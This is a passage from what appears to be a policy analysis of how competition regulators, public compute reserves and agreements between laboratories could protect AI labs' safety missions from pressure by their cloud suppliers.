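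Ferguson became the FTC's chair days after writing that statement. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration. In January 2026 Ferguson said the agency would look at deals in which large companies hire a startup's staff instead of buying the startup. Such scrutiny could deter licence-and-hire deals and so help a laboratory whose supplier wants its researchers.

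Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed several partnerships and imposed no conditions on any of them:

- In September 2024 it found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger but didn't threaten competition.
- That month it also found that it couldn't investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because the companies' British business was too small to qualify.
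- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control in British merger law.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved up to actual control.

The OpenAI decision is the most relevant to mission. The CMA considered Microsoft's part in Altman's return and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's compute, so it accepted that a supplier can gain control without owning a majority. But it was deciding whether a merger had taken place that might harm competition. A partner could push a laboratory to drop its safety tests without reducing competition, and the CMA would then have no reason to step in.

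Competition remedies can still help a mission indirectly. A ban on exclusive contracts, or on high fees for moving data to another cloud, would lower L for every laboratory. They can also do damage. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed in the search case that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its value and its ability to raise money, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. In the bargaining model, the sale would also have lowered S, since Google would have lost less if Anthropic failed.

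In these cases, only the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit as a charity, have made the mission a condition. Anthropic has no parent charity, so the attorneys general have no equivalent power over its trust.

### Public compute and agreements between laboratories

Contracts offer limited protection when there are few suppliers. Cen and colleagues found compute and hardware to be the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. They counted 740 organisations in that part, but relationships were as concentrated as if about 18 organisations shared them equally. They measured relationships recorded in public documents, not sales, and expect sales to be even more concentrated.

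Publicly owned compute would add a supplier that doesn't sell a competing model. Governments already run AI computers for researchers, but these are much smaller. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and uses about 5 megawatts, less than 0.3% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of that year. At Stargate's prices, even a half-gigawatt public reserve would cost about $25 billion, and its chips would need to be replaced within several years.

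Universities could use a compute reserve in normal times, on the understanding that a laboratory cut off by its supplier could take over part of it for a few months at full price. This would shorten the time the laboratory went without compute before finding a new supplier, lowering L as a longer notice period does. The reserve would be enough to keep essential services running but not to train a new frontier model.

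The strongest objection to public compute is that the state could become the dominant partner. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business with other companies because it disliked two of Anthropic's contract terms, and a government that also owned the laboratory's computers could have switched them off. An independent agency with allocation rules set by law, or a reserve shared by several countries, would make such pressure harder. A government could still change the law, so public compute is safer as a backup than as a main supply.

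Laboratories could also protect one another. If they all agreed to finish the same safety tests before releasing a model, a supplier would gain nothing by moving to a less careful rival. In the earlier example, moving to that rival was worth 80 to the supplier, and no acceptable payment could preserve the relationship. With the agreement, S would return to 10 and the laboratory could settle the dispute with money. Laboratories could also promise to lend each other compute in an emergency, although few have any to spare.

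Competition law is the strongest objection to such agreements. Rivals who jointly decide when to release products look much like a cartel, and a safety agreement could become a cover for raising prices or keeping out newcomers. The laboratories could reduce this risk by asking a government or an independent standards body to set the tests, and by not discussing prices or customers. Google, Amazon and SpaceX also develop their own models, so an agreement would protect a laboratory from its supplier only if the supplier's AI division joined too.
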